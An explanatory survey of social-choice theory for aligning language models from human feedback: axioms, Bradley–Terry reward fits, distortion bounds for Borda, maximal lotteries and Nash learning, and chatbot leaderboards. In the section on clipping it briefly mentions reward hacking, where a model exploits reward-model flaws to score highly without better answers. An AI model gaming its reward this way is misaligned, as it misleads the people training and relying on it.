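Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They consider maximum likelihood suitable when people are making noisy estimates of a common truth, and axioms suitable when people disagree because their values differ. The paper predates the one on distortion in linear social choice, and Ge and Vorobeychik co-wrote both.

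Maximising average utility satisfies unanimity, because if everyone values y more than z, y also has the higher average. But it can violate the majority axioms, which require A in the 60/40 example even though B has the higher average utility. I therefore regard a violation of unanimity as a clear defect, and a violation of a majority axiom as a defect only for someone who wants majorities to decide.

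An unrestricted fit satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third answer also prefers y to that answer, so y has a higher Borda score than z. But the fit fails the majority axioms, as the colour example shows. According to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, Borda still fails key axioms when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

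### A unanimous preference ranked backwards

Real reward models can't fit a separate score for each answer, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues study the case in which both the reward and people's utilities are linear in an answer's features, with negative weights allowed. They prove that the fitted reward model can then violate unanimity, even if everyone gives a complete and accurate ranking.

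The following version of their construction has six answers with two features each. Two thirds of people have weights (1, 1), and one third have weights (−1, 0). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons has weights of about (0.456, 0.024), and the last column gives its rewards.

| Answer | Features | Utility to the majority | Utility to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
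| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except c and c′. Everyone prefers c′, but the fitted reward ranks it below c.

The vote splits two to one on each disputed pair, which a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 would match. The gaps can't all be that size, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c. The best fit has nearly equal steps from c to b and from b to a. The first feature alone can produce these steps, so the fit puts almost all its weight on that feature, of which c′ has slightly less than c.

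Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than half the first, which would worsen the fit on the eight pairs that compare a, a′, b or b′ with c or c′. Wrongly ranking c above c′ adds very little to the loss by comparison, because their features are so close that the loss on this pair is about 0.695, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

The linear reward with the majority's weights, (1, 1), ranks c′ above c and matches the majority's preference on every pair. The fitted reward therefore violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency even though a linear reward satisfying both exists.

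Ge and colleagues prove that the same failures can occur with any loss that falls below its value at zero and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. This covers the hinge and exponential losses as well as Bradley–Terry. Their printed example places c′ slightly differently and gives majority weights that don't produce the stated ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that correcting the weights repairs the proof.

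### A rule that satisfies both axioms

With linear rewards, majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only majority choices can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce all the majority's choices, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. Without the vote shares, it can't distinguish a pair on which voters split 51 to 49 from one on which they all agreed, so it may reverse the unanimous one. Vote shares therefore matter even when they contain no information about how strongly people hold their preferences.

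Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It chooses only from rankings that some linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Of the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example above, it returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

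The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts an answer first if more than half of people rank it first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. Computing the ranking requires solving up to about m² small linear programmes for m answers. The rule doesn't need complete rankings, but it does need the majority preference for each pair of answers and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and don't claim that the rule trains better models.

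### Richer reward models and better-balanced data

The failure can also occur with reward models moderately richer than linear ones. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

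The counterexamples require more answers as the model becomes more complex. For polynomials of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. The answers also have to be in carefully chosen positions. The theorem shows that no fixed model of these kinds is safe on every dataset, but it doesn't estimate how often failures occur in practice.

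Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failures by a limit on how large the weights can effectively be. Disagreement between people penalises large weights, so fitting concentrates the limited weight on the directions in feature space that most affect the total loss. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different answers, have the most influence. Limiting the size of the weights directly can cause the same failure with a single, perfectly accurate person.

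This suggests changing the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly, all have the same length, and come from people of whom at least two have different directions of preference. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering every direction of a 768-dimensional space would be much harder. Even with such data, pairwise majority consistency can fail. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is desirable here, because when two groups disagree, it makes the reward switch entirely from one group's view to the other's once the other group exceeds 50%.

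They also suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. With three principles, the votes could often be unanimous, which will rarely happen with thousands of annotators.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part caused by features that fail to distinguish answers and a part caused by majority cycles, which no single score can represent. Finer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles. In the paper's experiments, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding finer features can't worsen the best possible fit, because any score based on the coarse features is still available. The increase in loss must therefore come from how the reward is fitted or from limited data.

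### Reducing violations directly

Leximax Copeland returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate correction, or slack, to each answer's linear reward. Their method drops some majority preferences to break cycles, then requires the corrected rewards to respect the rest, along with every unanimous preference. It uses a linear programme to minimise the total slack plus a penalty for comparisons that the linear rewards get wrong without slack.

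They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups deliberating on political questions. In each case, five people ranked four statements. With 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features, the results were:

| Preferences reversed by the linear reward | New programme | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 1.72% | 22.71% |
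| All | 1.39% | 17.51% |

The programme also ran about four times as fast. However, these percentages cover the same preferences that the programme was built to satisfy, so they don't show how well the reward ranks new statements. The axioms are guaranteed only with the slack included, and a new statement has no slack. The Bradley–Terry fit also had a different objective, which was to match vote shares, with no special reward for agreeing with a narrow majority.

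### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, view standard practice more favourably. Because labels are expensive, developers often collect only one for each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking. If the scores are unrestricted and every pair has exactly one label, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency.

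But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the colour group labels each pair, independently of the others. Blue beats each of the other colours by majority in the full group, but it wins both of its recorded comparisons only 36% of the time, while Red wins both of its own 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. The theorem guarantees that the fit respects the recorded labels, but those labels may not represent the population.

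If one person labels all the pairs for a prompt, the fit reproduces that person's ranking. But a real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so labels from different people on similar answers probably mix again, which would bring the fit back towards vote shares. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority axioms largely incidental. For pairs with several labels, they recommend taking the majority label before fitting.

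### If the choices were noisy

The equivalence with Borda would still hold, because it applies to any win rates. Unrestricted fitting would also still preserve unanimous preferences. If everyone values y more than z, each person is more likely to pick y over any third answer than to pick z over it, so y's Borda score is higher.

The linear counterexample depends on accurate reports. Suppose the same people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities rescaled so that the largest gap is 1. At β = 4.6, the fitted weights are about (0.27, 0.37), and c′ correctly ranks above c. The majority prefers b to c by twice as much as it prefers a to b, while the minority's two gaps are equal. When choices are noisy, this difference affects the win rates, so the second feature gets weight. At β = 30, people make almost no mistakes when comparing the widely separated answers, and the violation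 returns. Noise may not prevent violations in other examples.

Rules that rely on unanimous labels would become less reliable. Suppose five annotators all prefer y to z by 0.1, with β = 4.6. They all pick y only 8.7% of the time, and they all pick z 0.9% of the time. A rule that enforces unanimous labels would usually not apply, and when it did, it would enforce the wrong preference about one time in eleven.

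Majority labels also might no longer show what most people prefer. With enough noisy labels in the 60/40 example, the recorded majority would choose B, although most people prefer A. A rule that satisfies the majority axioms on the recorded data would then pick B, which has the higher average utility, but would violate those axioms with respect to people's actual preferences.

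## Noisy comparisons from people with different utilities

When people choose with some randomness, the win rates in the 60/40 example favour B, which has the higher average utility. In some other populations, win rates favour the option with lower average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove bounds on how much average utility a rule can lose by relying on such win rates. The bounds depend on β but not on the number of options.

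### The model

Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are otherwise unrestricted. A population is a probability distribution over lists of such utilities, and each participant's list is a new random draw from it.

Each participant answers the same number of comparisons, possibly just one. The two options in each comparison come independently from a fixed distribution that gives every option some chance of appearing. The participant picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), and β is the same for everyone.

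One person's answers may depend on each other in any way. For example, they could all come from a single noisy ranking, so that the person never contradicts themselves. The proofs only require that each comparison, taken separately, has the right probability.

Distortion is now the worst case over populations as the number of participants grows without limit. It therefore measures how much a rule loses because of the form of the reports, and excludes errors caused by a small sample. The analysis treats one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover how a model generalises across prompts.

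### What pooled choices leave out

If all the comparisons came from one person, they would reveal that person's utility gaps, so a rule could choose the best option and achieve a distortion of 1.

When people have different utilities, we can't recover their average utility by averaging their choices and then inverting the choice curve. In the 60/40 example with β = 4.6, A wins 37.4% of comparisons. A single person who chose A that often would prefer B by 0.11, but B's true advantage in average utility is 0.30.

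Sometimes the win rate contains no information about which option is better. Suppose 18.7% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.1. The small group picks A 99% of the time, and the large group picks A 38.7% of the time. A's win rate is one half, although its average utility is 0.187 and B's is 0.081. If we swap the names of A and B, the win rate is still one half, but now B is better. A population in which everyone is indifferent would produce the same data.

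Having more participants or knowing β wouldn't help. Gölz and colleagues contrast this problem with earlier work, in which the best policy was indeterminate because nobody knew the form of the noise. In their setting, the form of the noise is known, and the uncertainty comes entirely from differences between people.

A linear choice function would remove the problem. Suppose people picked x over y with probability ½ + ½(u(x) − u(y)). The overall win rate would then be the same function of the average utility difference, so that difference could be calculated from the win rate. In the 60/40 example, A would win 35% of comparisons, which is one half minus half of B's 0.30 advantage in average utility.

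In Caragiannis and Procaccia's scheme, agents vote with probabilities equal to their utilities. The scheme works for the same reason, and it inspired Gölz and colleagues' proof. No event in Bradley–Terry comparisons has a probability that is linear in the utilities, so the proof bounds the probability curve above and below with straight lines.

### Straight lines around the curve

Let g = u(x) − u(y) be one person's utility gap. Two slopes matter:

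- S = β/4, the slope of the choice curve at g = 0, where it is steepest.
- s = σ(β) − ½, the slope of the straight line joining the curve's values at g = 0 and g = 1. By symmetry, the line from g = −1 to g = 0 has the same slope.

For positive g, the curve flattens as g grows, so it lies below its tangent at zero. For negative g, it bends the other way and lies below the line that joins its values at −1 and 0. Therefore

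σ(βg) − ½ ≤ S × g if g ≥ 0, and σ(βg) − ½ ≤ s × g if g < 0.

Because s is no larger than S and utilities are never negative, both right-hand sides are at most S × u(x) − s × u(y). This expression is linear in the utilities, so it survives averaging. If U(x) is the average utility of x and p(x ≻ y) is its win rate against y, then

s × U(x) − S × U(y) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ S × U(x) − s × U(y).

The lower bound follows from the upper one by swapping x and y. This is the linearisation lemma.

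Suppose x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The upper bound must then be at least zero, so U(y) is at most S/s times U(x). Call this ratio K:

K = S/s = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 4.6, S is about 1.15, s is 0.49 and K is about 2.34. An option that wins at least half of its comparisons with another therefore has at least 43% of the other's average utility, no matter how people's tastes vary.

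For most populations, the lemma's bound is loose. In the 60/40 example, it guarantees only that A's win rate is at most 58%, while the true rate is 37.4%. The bound is nearly tight when the people who prefer x value it only slightly and y not at all, while those who prefer y value it at 1 and x at 0.

### Maximal lotteries

When there are many options, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that no option beats all the others. A maximal lottery handles this by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no single option or other lottery beats it in a pairwise comparison.

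A maximal lottery is an optimal random strategy for a game in which two players each pick an option. The first player's payoff is the margin of their option over the opponent's, where the margin of x over y is p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x). The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so with optimal play neither can expect to win. A linear programme can compute the strategy. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

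If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. In the colour example with accurate reports, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the lottery picks blue. How often green appears in the comparisons doesn't change this, because the margin between two options depends only on comparisons of those two.

The lottery's probabilities can change abruptly when margins are close to zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three chatbots and two language groups. Within each group, the winner of every comparison gets 80% of the votes. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. If 49% of users speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and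 model 2 about 1%. If 51% speak English, model 1 gets 100%.

Adding exact copies of an option is harmless because they only share the option's probability with it. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how close they are to the original.

The lottery's distortion is at most K, and the proof takes one application of the lemma. Let π be the lottery, U(π) its expected average utility, and x* the option with the highest average utility. By definition, π wins at least half of its comparisons with x*, so

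0 ≤ S × U(π) − s × U(x*), and therefore U(x*) ≤ K × U(π).

The rule does not use β, which affects only the guarantee. At β = 4.6, the guarantee is about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call "quite reasonable" for a worst case. If people picked the worst possible option over the best only 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, β would be 6.9 and the guarantee would be 3.46.

### Borda loses more

An unrestricted reward model ranks options by Borda score, so RLHF has the same distortion as Borda when nothing limits how far the model may move. The Borda winner may never have been compared directly with the best option, so the proof has to connect them through the options they were compared with, and it uses the lemma twice.

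Let w be the Borda winner, and let V be the average utility of an option drawn from the comparison distribution. Borda scores average one half, so w scores at least one half, and the lemma gives V ≤ K × U(w). The winner also scores at least as high as x*, so the lemma gives

S × U(w) − s × V ≥ s × U(x*) − S × V.

Replacing V with its upper limit gives U(x*) ≤ K² × U(w). With β = 4.6, the bound is about 5.5.

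*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improved this to 2K, which is better than K² once β exceeds about 3.8. The argument, in condensed form, compares the winner and the best option with an imaginary option that everyone values at zero. The curve's slope is never more than S, so the winner's Borda score is at most S × U(w) above the imaginary option's. The best option's score is at least s × (U(x*) − V) above it. Since the winner has the higher score, K × U(w) ≥ U(x*) − V. Adding the earlier inequality, K × U(w) ≥ V, gives U(x*) ≤ 2K × U(w).

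Borda can't match maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three groups of people and three options. Here are their utilities in a version with β = 4.6:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Option a ties with b, and c narrowly beats b. If nearly every comparison involves b, these results determine the Borda scores, and c wins even though a's average utility is about 3.15 times c's. Option a would beat c in 50.8% of direct comparisons, but the data contain too few of these to affect the scores. A maximal lottery would give c zero probability, because it gives the margin between a and c full weight however rarely the two are compared.

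The table below compares the bounds, using the lower of Borda's K² and 2K as the upper limit. The error rate is the probability of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1.

| β | Error rate on the largest gap | Maximal lotteries | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 10.0 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 25 | 47 to 50 |

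For large β, Borda's distortion is close to β, about twice that of maximal lotteries.

### The ranking of voting rules reverses

With accurate reports, plurality has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules, while Borda's distortion is unbounded. Alipour and Goyal show that noise reverses this. In their model, people submit whole rankings, filling each place by choosing among the remaining options with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the person's utility for the option. The comparison between any two options then follows the Bradley–Terry model.

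| Rule | Accurate reports, unit-sum utilities | Noisy rankings, utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | at least about half the smaller of m and e^β |
| Random dictatorship | order m√m | close to m or more for large β |
| Borda | unbounded | at most 2K |
| Copeland | unbounded | at most 2K |
| Maximal lotteries | unbounded | K |

Plurality still suffers from vote-splitting. Suppose there are 50 options and β = 4.6. Option W has utility 1 for 3% of people and 0 for everyone else, while each of the other 49 options has utility 1 for the remaining 97% and 0 for the 3%. Each of those 49 options gets just under 2% of first places, so W wins with slightly over 2%, even though its average utility is about 1/32 of any other option's. W would lose under Borda and Copeland, because it loses almost every comparison made by the 97%.

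Noise helps Borda because it rules out the populations that cause its unbounded distortion. With accurate reports, an option can win all its comparisons against a worthless one even if people value it only slightly more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a slight preference produces a win rate barely above one half, so an option can't get a high win rate unless people value it substantially.

Copeland has the same upper bound as Borda, and its distortion also approaches β when β is large. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large β, any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries. The best possible distortion for deterministic rules in general is unknown.

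### Why the limit is K

The bound for maximal lotteries can't be improved when there are many options and each person answers one comparison. The proof uses a population in which every win rate is exactly one half.

In one example, there are 100 options and β = 4.6. About 2.3% of people value option *a* at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value *a* at 0 and every other option at 0.01. In comparisons with *a*, the small group picks *a* 99% of the time and the large group picks it 48.9% of the time, so *a* is picked 50% of the time overall. Everyone is indifferent between any two of the other options, so those comparisons also split evenly.

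The average utility of a is 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of every other option. But every comparison looks like a fair coin toss, and this would still be true if any other option took a's place. So for at least one choice of the special option, the rule picks it with a probability of at most 1/100, and then loses a factor of 2.31. The same argument gives a loss of 2.07 with ten options and 1.40 with two, because a random guess is right more often when there are fewer options. As the number of options grows and the large group's utilities shrink towards zero, the loss approaches K.

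This bound covers every voting rule, including rules that use the value of β, as long as each person answers only one comparison. If people answer two or more, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for rules that give at most 1/m probability to a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other by majority. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition. In the proof, the large group values the other options at slightly more than 0.01, so that a narrowly loses every comparison. Any such rule must then choose a with probability at most 1/m, although a is still more than twice as good as any other option. The bound also holds for rules that give at least 1 − 1/m probability to any option that beats all the others by majority.

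A rule outside these classes might do better by using correlations between each person's answers. Suppose people's errors are independent and each person compares a with two different options. Then 25.6% of people pick a both times, because the small group does so consistently, compared with 25.0% for any other option. With enough people, a rule could use this difference to identify a, even though every win rate is one half.

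The example also shows that distortion can be high when little utility is lost. Option a is 2.34 times as good as the others, but its advantage is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal count this as a limitation of the framework, since people choose according to differences in utility while distortion is a ratio. Majority voting between two options can lose more in absolute terms, up to about 0.20 when β = 4.6. This largest loss occurs when about 41% of people prefer the losing option by 1 and the rest prefer the winner by 0.37, and distortion is then at most about 1.9.

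### Very accurate and very noisy choices

As β grows, reports become more accurate but the guarantee gets worse, because K grows without limit, at a rate of about β/2. In the limit, 51% of people could prefer x to y by one millionth while the other 49% prefer y by 1, and x would still win the vote.

For very large β, we can get a better guarantee by ignoring the votes. A uniform draw from m options picks the best one with probability 1/m, so its distortion is at most m. With ten options and β = 50, this bound is 10, compared with 25 for maximal lotteries. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which reaches K only when there are many options. As with uniform projection in the linear model, a better guarantee doesn't make the draw a sensible way to learn what people want.

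As β shrinks towards zero, the choice curve becomes almost straight over the range of possible gaps. K is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 1.0008 at β = 0.1. But at β = 0.1, even an option that everyone values at 1 wins only 52.5% of comparisons with one that everyone values at 0.

The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to 1/β². Suppose everyone prefers x to y by 0.1, and we want x's expected lead to be two standard errors. At β = 1, x wins 52.5% of comparisons, so about 1,600 are enough. At β = 0.1, we need about 160,000, and at β = 0.01 about 16 million. Gölz and colleagues' finite-sample result reflects this dependence on β. For maximal lotteries with n participants, the main error term is proportional to 1/(β√n), up to a logarithmic factor, when all pairs are common in the data.

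When some pairs are rare, the number of comparisons of the rarest pair matters more. So the number of options affects how much data the rule needs, though not the distortion bound. With 1,000 equally common options, there are almost 500,000 pairs, and collecting 1,600 comparisons for each would take about 800 million comparisons in total. The theorem therefore doesn't give a developer a way to learn all the win rates between responses a language model might write.

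Adding noise to the recorded labels wouldn't improve the guarantee. If a developer flips each label with a fixed probability below one half, every margin shrinks by the same factor. The choice curve becomes shallower but no straighter, so weak preferences still appear too large relative to strong ones.

### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and ranks chatbots by their fitted scores. Gölz and colleagues point out that this setting closely matches their model of voting. The options are the chatbots, and each draw from the population is a random user with a random prompt. A chatbot's average utility then measures how useful it is across users and tasks.

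If the site drew both chatbots in each comparison independently, the top-ranked one would be the Borda winner. With β = 4.6, another chatbot on the list could have an average utility about 3.15 times as high as the winner's, but no more than 4.69 times as high. These limits are for the worst possible population and selection of pairs, and nobody has shown that real leaderboards come near them.

Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often and chooses pairs adaptively. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two options in a pair aren't independent draws, the distortion of the fitted ranking can be unbounded for any β. They don't show that Chatbot Arena's sampling has this effect, and they leave open whether it biases the rankings.

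They also ask whether Copeland or maximal lotteries would make better leaderboards. Both depend on the margin for each pair, not on how often the pair appears, provided there are enough votes to estimate the margin. The bounds of 2K for Copeland and K for maximal lotteries therefore still hold when a site shows some pairs more often than others. With maximal lotteries, however, a leaderboard would report a group of top chatbots with probabilities instead of a full ranking.

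Khalaf and colleagues computed such a lottery from votes on LMArena, and it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they split the votes into four groups by prompt language, this choice did noticeably worse for some languages. They therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lottery's lowest win rate across all groups and opponents. On the same data, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and its worst result across the language groups was substantially better.

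This protection can lower average utility. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in the pooled votes, so a lottery that sometimes picks other models wins less than half of its pooled comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proof that a lottery's distortion is at most K requires the lottery to win at least half of its comparisons with the best option, so the proof doesn't apply if Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the highest average utility. Khalaf and colleagues don't assume that users have utilities, and their guarantee covers only each group's win rates.

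## RLHF and Nash learning when the model must stay near its starting point

The bounds for Borda and maximal lotteries apply when a rule can choose any option. Developers, however, limit how far training can move a language model from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues assume noisy choices and rank training methods by the average utility they guarantee under this limit. Nash learning keeps the guarantee of maximal lotteries, while RLHF can do far worse than Borda.

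### How the limit works

The distance of a trained policy π from the reference policy is the KL divergence

Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the model always gives one answer, the average is ln(1/q), where q is that answer's probability under the reference policy. This is 0.69 if q is one half and 13.8 if q is one in a million. A fixed limit on the average therefore makes it easier to promote common answers than rare ones. Distortion now compares a method's policy with the best policy that the same limit allows.

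In practice, RLHF usually replaces the fixed budget with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gölz and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent, since a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a budget equal to its own KL divergence from the reference policy. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, leads to the same policy, so their results for RLHF also apply to DPO.

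With a penalty, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and λ = 0.5. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 give them probabilities of 51%, 42% and 7%, while scores of 1, 0.1 and 0 give 77%, 13% and 10%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that the order of the utilities determines the best policy without a penalty, but generally not with one.

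### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues credit to Munos and colleagues (2024), does not use scores. It uses the same game as maximal lotteries, except that both players must choose policies within the budget. The resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the linearisation lemma gives the same bound as before, K.

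The proof requires only that the set of permitted policies be closed and convex, so other measures of distance work too. Convex means that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. With a penalty, the guarantee covers only comparisons with policies no further from the reference than the trained policy is. A heavy penalty weakens the guarantee because it leaves few such policies.

When people mostly agree, Nash learning loses much less than K allows. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a bound based on the gap between what people would get on average from their own favourite answers and what they get on average from the best permitted policy. Apart from sampling error, Nash learning falls short of that policy by at most K − 1 times this gap. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.7, and β = 4.6, Nash learning delivers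 at least 0.57, while the general bound guarantees only 0.30.

### How RLHF misjudges a rarely compared pair

RLHF has no such guarantee, because its scores depend on how answers fare against those in the dataset, which may differ greatly from the answers the model can reach. The following example adapts Gölz and colleagues' construction to β = 4.6.

| Answer | Utility to 4% of people | Utility to 96% of people | Average utility | Share of sampled answers | Win rate against c |
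|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.05% | 4.6% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.960 | 99.9% | – |

Answer a is about five times as good as b on average and would beat it in 70% of direct comparisons. But b does slightly better against c. The minority picks b over c 99% of the time and is indifferent between a and c, which alone would put b ahead by about 2 percentage points. The majority's preference for a over b offsets only 1.6 of those points. The majority finds both answers so much worse than c that the gap of 0.217 between them barely changes how often each is chosen over c.

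Only about one in two million sampled pairs consists of a and b, so comparisons between them have little effect on the fit. The fit gives b a score 0.08 above a's.

With no limit on distance, this error would be harmless, because RLHF would choose c. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b about half the time each and almost never produces c, and the budget is ln 2. The model can then move all its probability to either a or b, but can put very little on c. As c's reference probability approaches zero, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b and loses a factor of 5.2. Nash learning would put nearly all of it on a.

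The loss grows exponentially with β. In the paper's own version, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), and a's average utility is e^β/(10β) times b's. That is about 2.2 at β = 4.6, 220 at β = 10 and 2.4 million at β = 20, while Nash learning's bounds are 2.3, 5 and 10. (The main text prints the share as being of order e^β, which would exceed 1. The appendix has the correct formula, which is of order e^(−β).)

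Nash learning's advantage here depends on knowing how often a beats b. Even a dataset with a million comparisons would probably contain none between these two answers, so Nash learning would also have to rely on a guess.

Choosing pairs differently would reduce the number of comparisons needed. Brodkey and colleagues draw one answer from the policy they are currently training and the other uniformly from the remaining answers, which concentrates comparisons on answers the model is likely to give. The number of comparisons their guarantee requires is then proportional to m − 1 for m answers, rather than m(m − 1)/2 with uniformly drawn pairs. For 1,000 answers, these factors are 999 and 499,500.

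### The reply: mismatch between data and reference

Gölz and colleagues note that their example relies on a large difference between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy writes. They leave open what happens when the two distributions match. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, largely answered this question for RLHF with clipped rewards. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.)

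Let μ be the distribution that generates the answers in the preference data, and let B be an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and the reference policy. This ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under one distribution than the other. For a representative range of penalty strengths, Oko and colleagues prove that the distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors, and that this bound is tight. When the distributions match, B is zero and the formula does not apply literally, but they prove that the distortion is then of order β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

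In the worked example, the mismatch has to be extreme. The score of c is about 3 above b's, while b's is only 0.08 above a's, so RLHF shifts probability to c if the limit on distance from the reference model allows it. For RLHF to put 99% of its probability on b, the reference probability of c has to be around 10^(−80), a log ratio of about 184. If c's reference probability is one in a million, the log ratio is 14. RLHF then gives a 40%, b 53% and c 7%, and it loses a factor of only about 1.3.

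Gölz and colleagues' proof sets c's reference probability below e^(−2e^β), so the log ratio exceeds 2e^β. This makes B exponential in β, which is why the example's loss is also exponential in β, so the two papers don't contradict each other. If developers instead drew the answers for comparison from the reference policy, nearly all comparisons between different answers would be between a and b, and a would get the higher score.

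The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes matched RLHF as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model, but a distortion of order β is a weaker guarantee than that. According to Gölz and colleagues, Borda's lower bound still applies to ordinary RLHF in the matched case. At β = 4.6, RLHF can therefore have a distortion of 3.15, compared with at most 2.34 for Nash learning. Matching removes the exponential gap between the methods but leaves a factor of about two for large β.

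### What clipping does

Clipping replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. Developers already use it against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model to score highly without giving better answers (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025).

Bounding the range of scores also limits how far a penalised model can move. The trained policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which has zero penalty. So λ times the KL divergence can't exceed the gain in expected score, which can't exceed the width of the range. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this argument to show that training with bounded rewards keeps a model near its reference. With scores between −2 and 2 and λ = 1, the divergence is at most 4.

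In the worked example, clipping can remove most of the harm. If developers set c's score to 0 and clip all scores to between −2 and 2, the scores of a and b, which were both near −3, become −2. RLHF then keeps a and b equally likely and loses a factor of about 1.6, even when c's reference probability is 10^(−80). But clipping would have created the same tie if the fit had ranked a and b correctly, so it discards accurate information about low-scoring answers along with the errors.

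Because Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipping, their upper bound doesn't automatically apply to the unclipped method in the earlier paper.

### How close real training comes to a match

In the pipeline Halpern and colleagues describe, a generative model produces the candidate answers, and the reference policy is typically a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning. If both are the same model with the same sampling settings, their distributions are identical.

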